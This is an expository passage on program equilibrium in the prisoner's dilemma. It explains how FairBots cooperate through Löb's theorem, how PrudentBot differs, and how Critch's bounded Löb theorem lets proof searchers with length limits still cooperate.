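Kosoy compares Newcomb's problem to playing the prisoner's dilemma against FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each has to predict a program that is trying to predict it. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and five colleagues showed that the two cooperate if their proof searches are unlimited.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle to self-trust in the earlier discussion of Vingean reflection. A simpler program shows how the theorem works here. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it will itself print 1, and prints 1 if it finds one. The program does print 1, though one might expect it to search forever. The axioms prove that if such a proof exists, the program will find it and print 1. By Löb's theorem, they also prove that the program prints 1, without any condition, so the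 proof exists and the program finds it.

For two FairBots, let X be the statement that both cooperate. If X has a proof, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and X is true. This implication is provable from the axioms, so by Löb's theorem X is too. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. A simpler program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect if the other's code had an extra blank line.

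FairBot never cooperates with a player who defects, provided its axioms prove only true statements. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 points when defecting would have earned 4. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. Before cooperating, PrudentBot checks that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Checking this for FairBot requires slightly stronger axioms than FairBot's own, because the result depends on FairBot's axioms being consistent.

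A real program has to stop searching at some point. Suppose each FairBot searches only proofs of up to k bits and defects if it finds none. It might seem that both must now defect. There are about 2ᵏ possible proofs of k bits, so tracing the other player's search step by step would take a proof far longer than k. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem under which they still cooperate if k is large enough. The argument goes roughly as follows:

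1. If X has a proof of at most k bits, both programs find it and X is true. The proof of this implication has almost the same length for every k, because k appears in it only as a number, which takes about log₂ k bits to write.
2. Construct a sentence that states, in effect, "if this sentence has a short proof, then X is true".
3. Suppose that this sentence has a short proof. The axioms can check that proof and combine it with the sentence to get a proof of X. If this fits within k bits, step 1 shows that X is true. This reasoning proves the sentence from step 2.
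4. If the proof of the sentence is itself short enough, X follows.

The length of the whole proof grows only with the logarithm of k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough. For example, if the proof takes 10,000 + 50 log₂ k bits, a limit of 11,000 bits is enough, because the proof then takes about 10,670. Critch's theorem requires only that the permitted proof length grow faster than log k.

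Any two FairBots cooperate if both of their limits are above some threshold, even if the limits differ so much that one program can trace the other's entire search. Being faster does not hurt that program, because it cooperates as soon as it can prove that the other will. Drescher's agent, in contrast, uses what it learns about the predictor to take an extra $1,000.

Searching for the proof by brute force is still infeasible, since there are about 2¹¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 11,000 bits. But checking a proof is much faster than finding one, so two programs that took a ready-made proof as input, along with each other's source code, could verify it in a fraction of a second.
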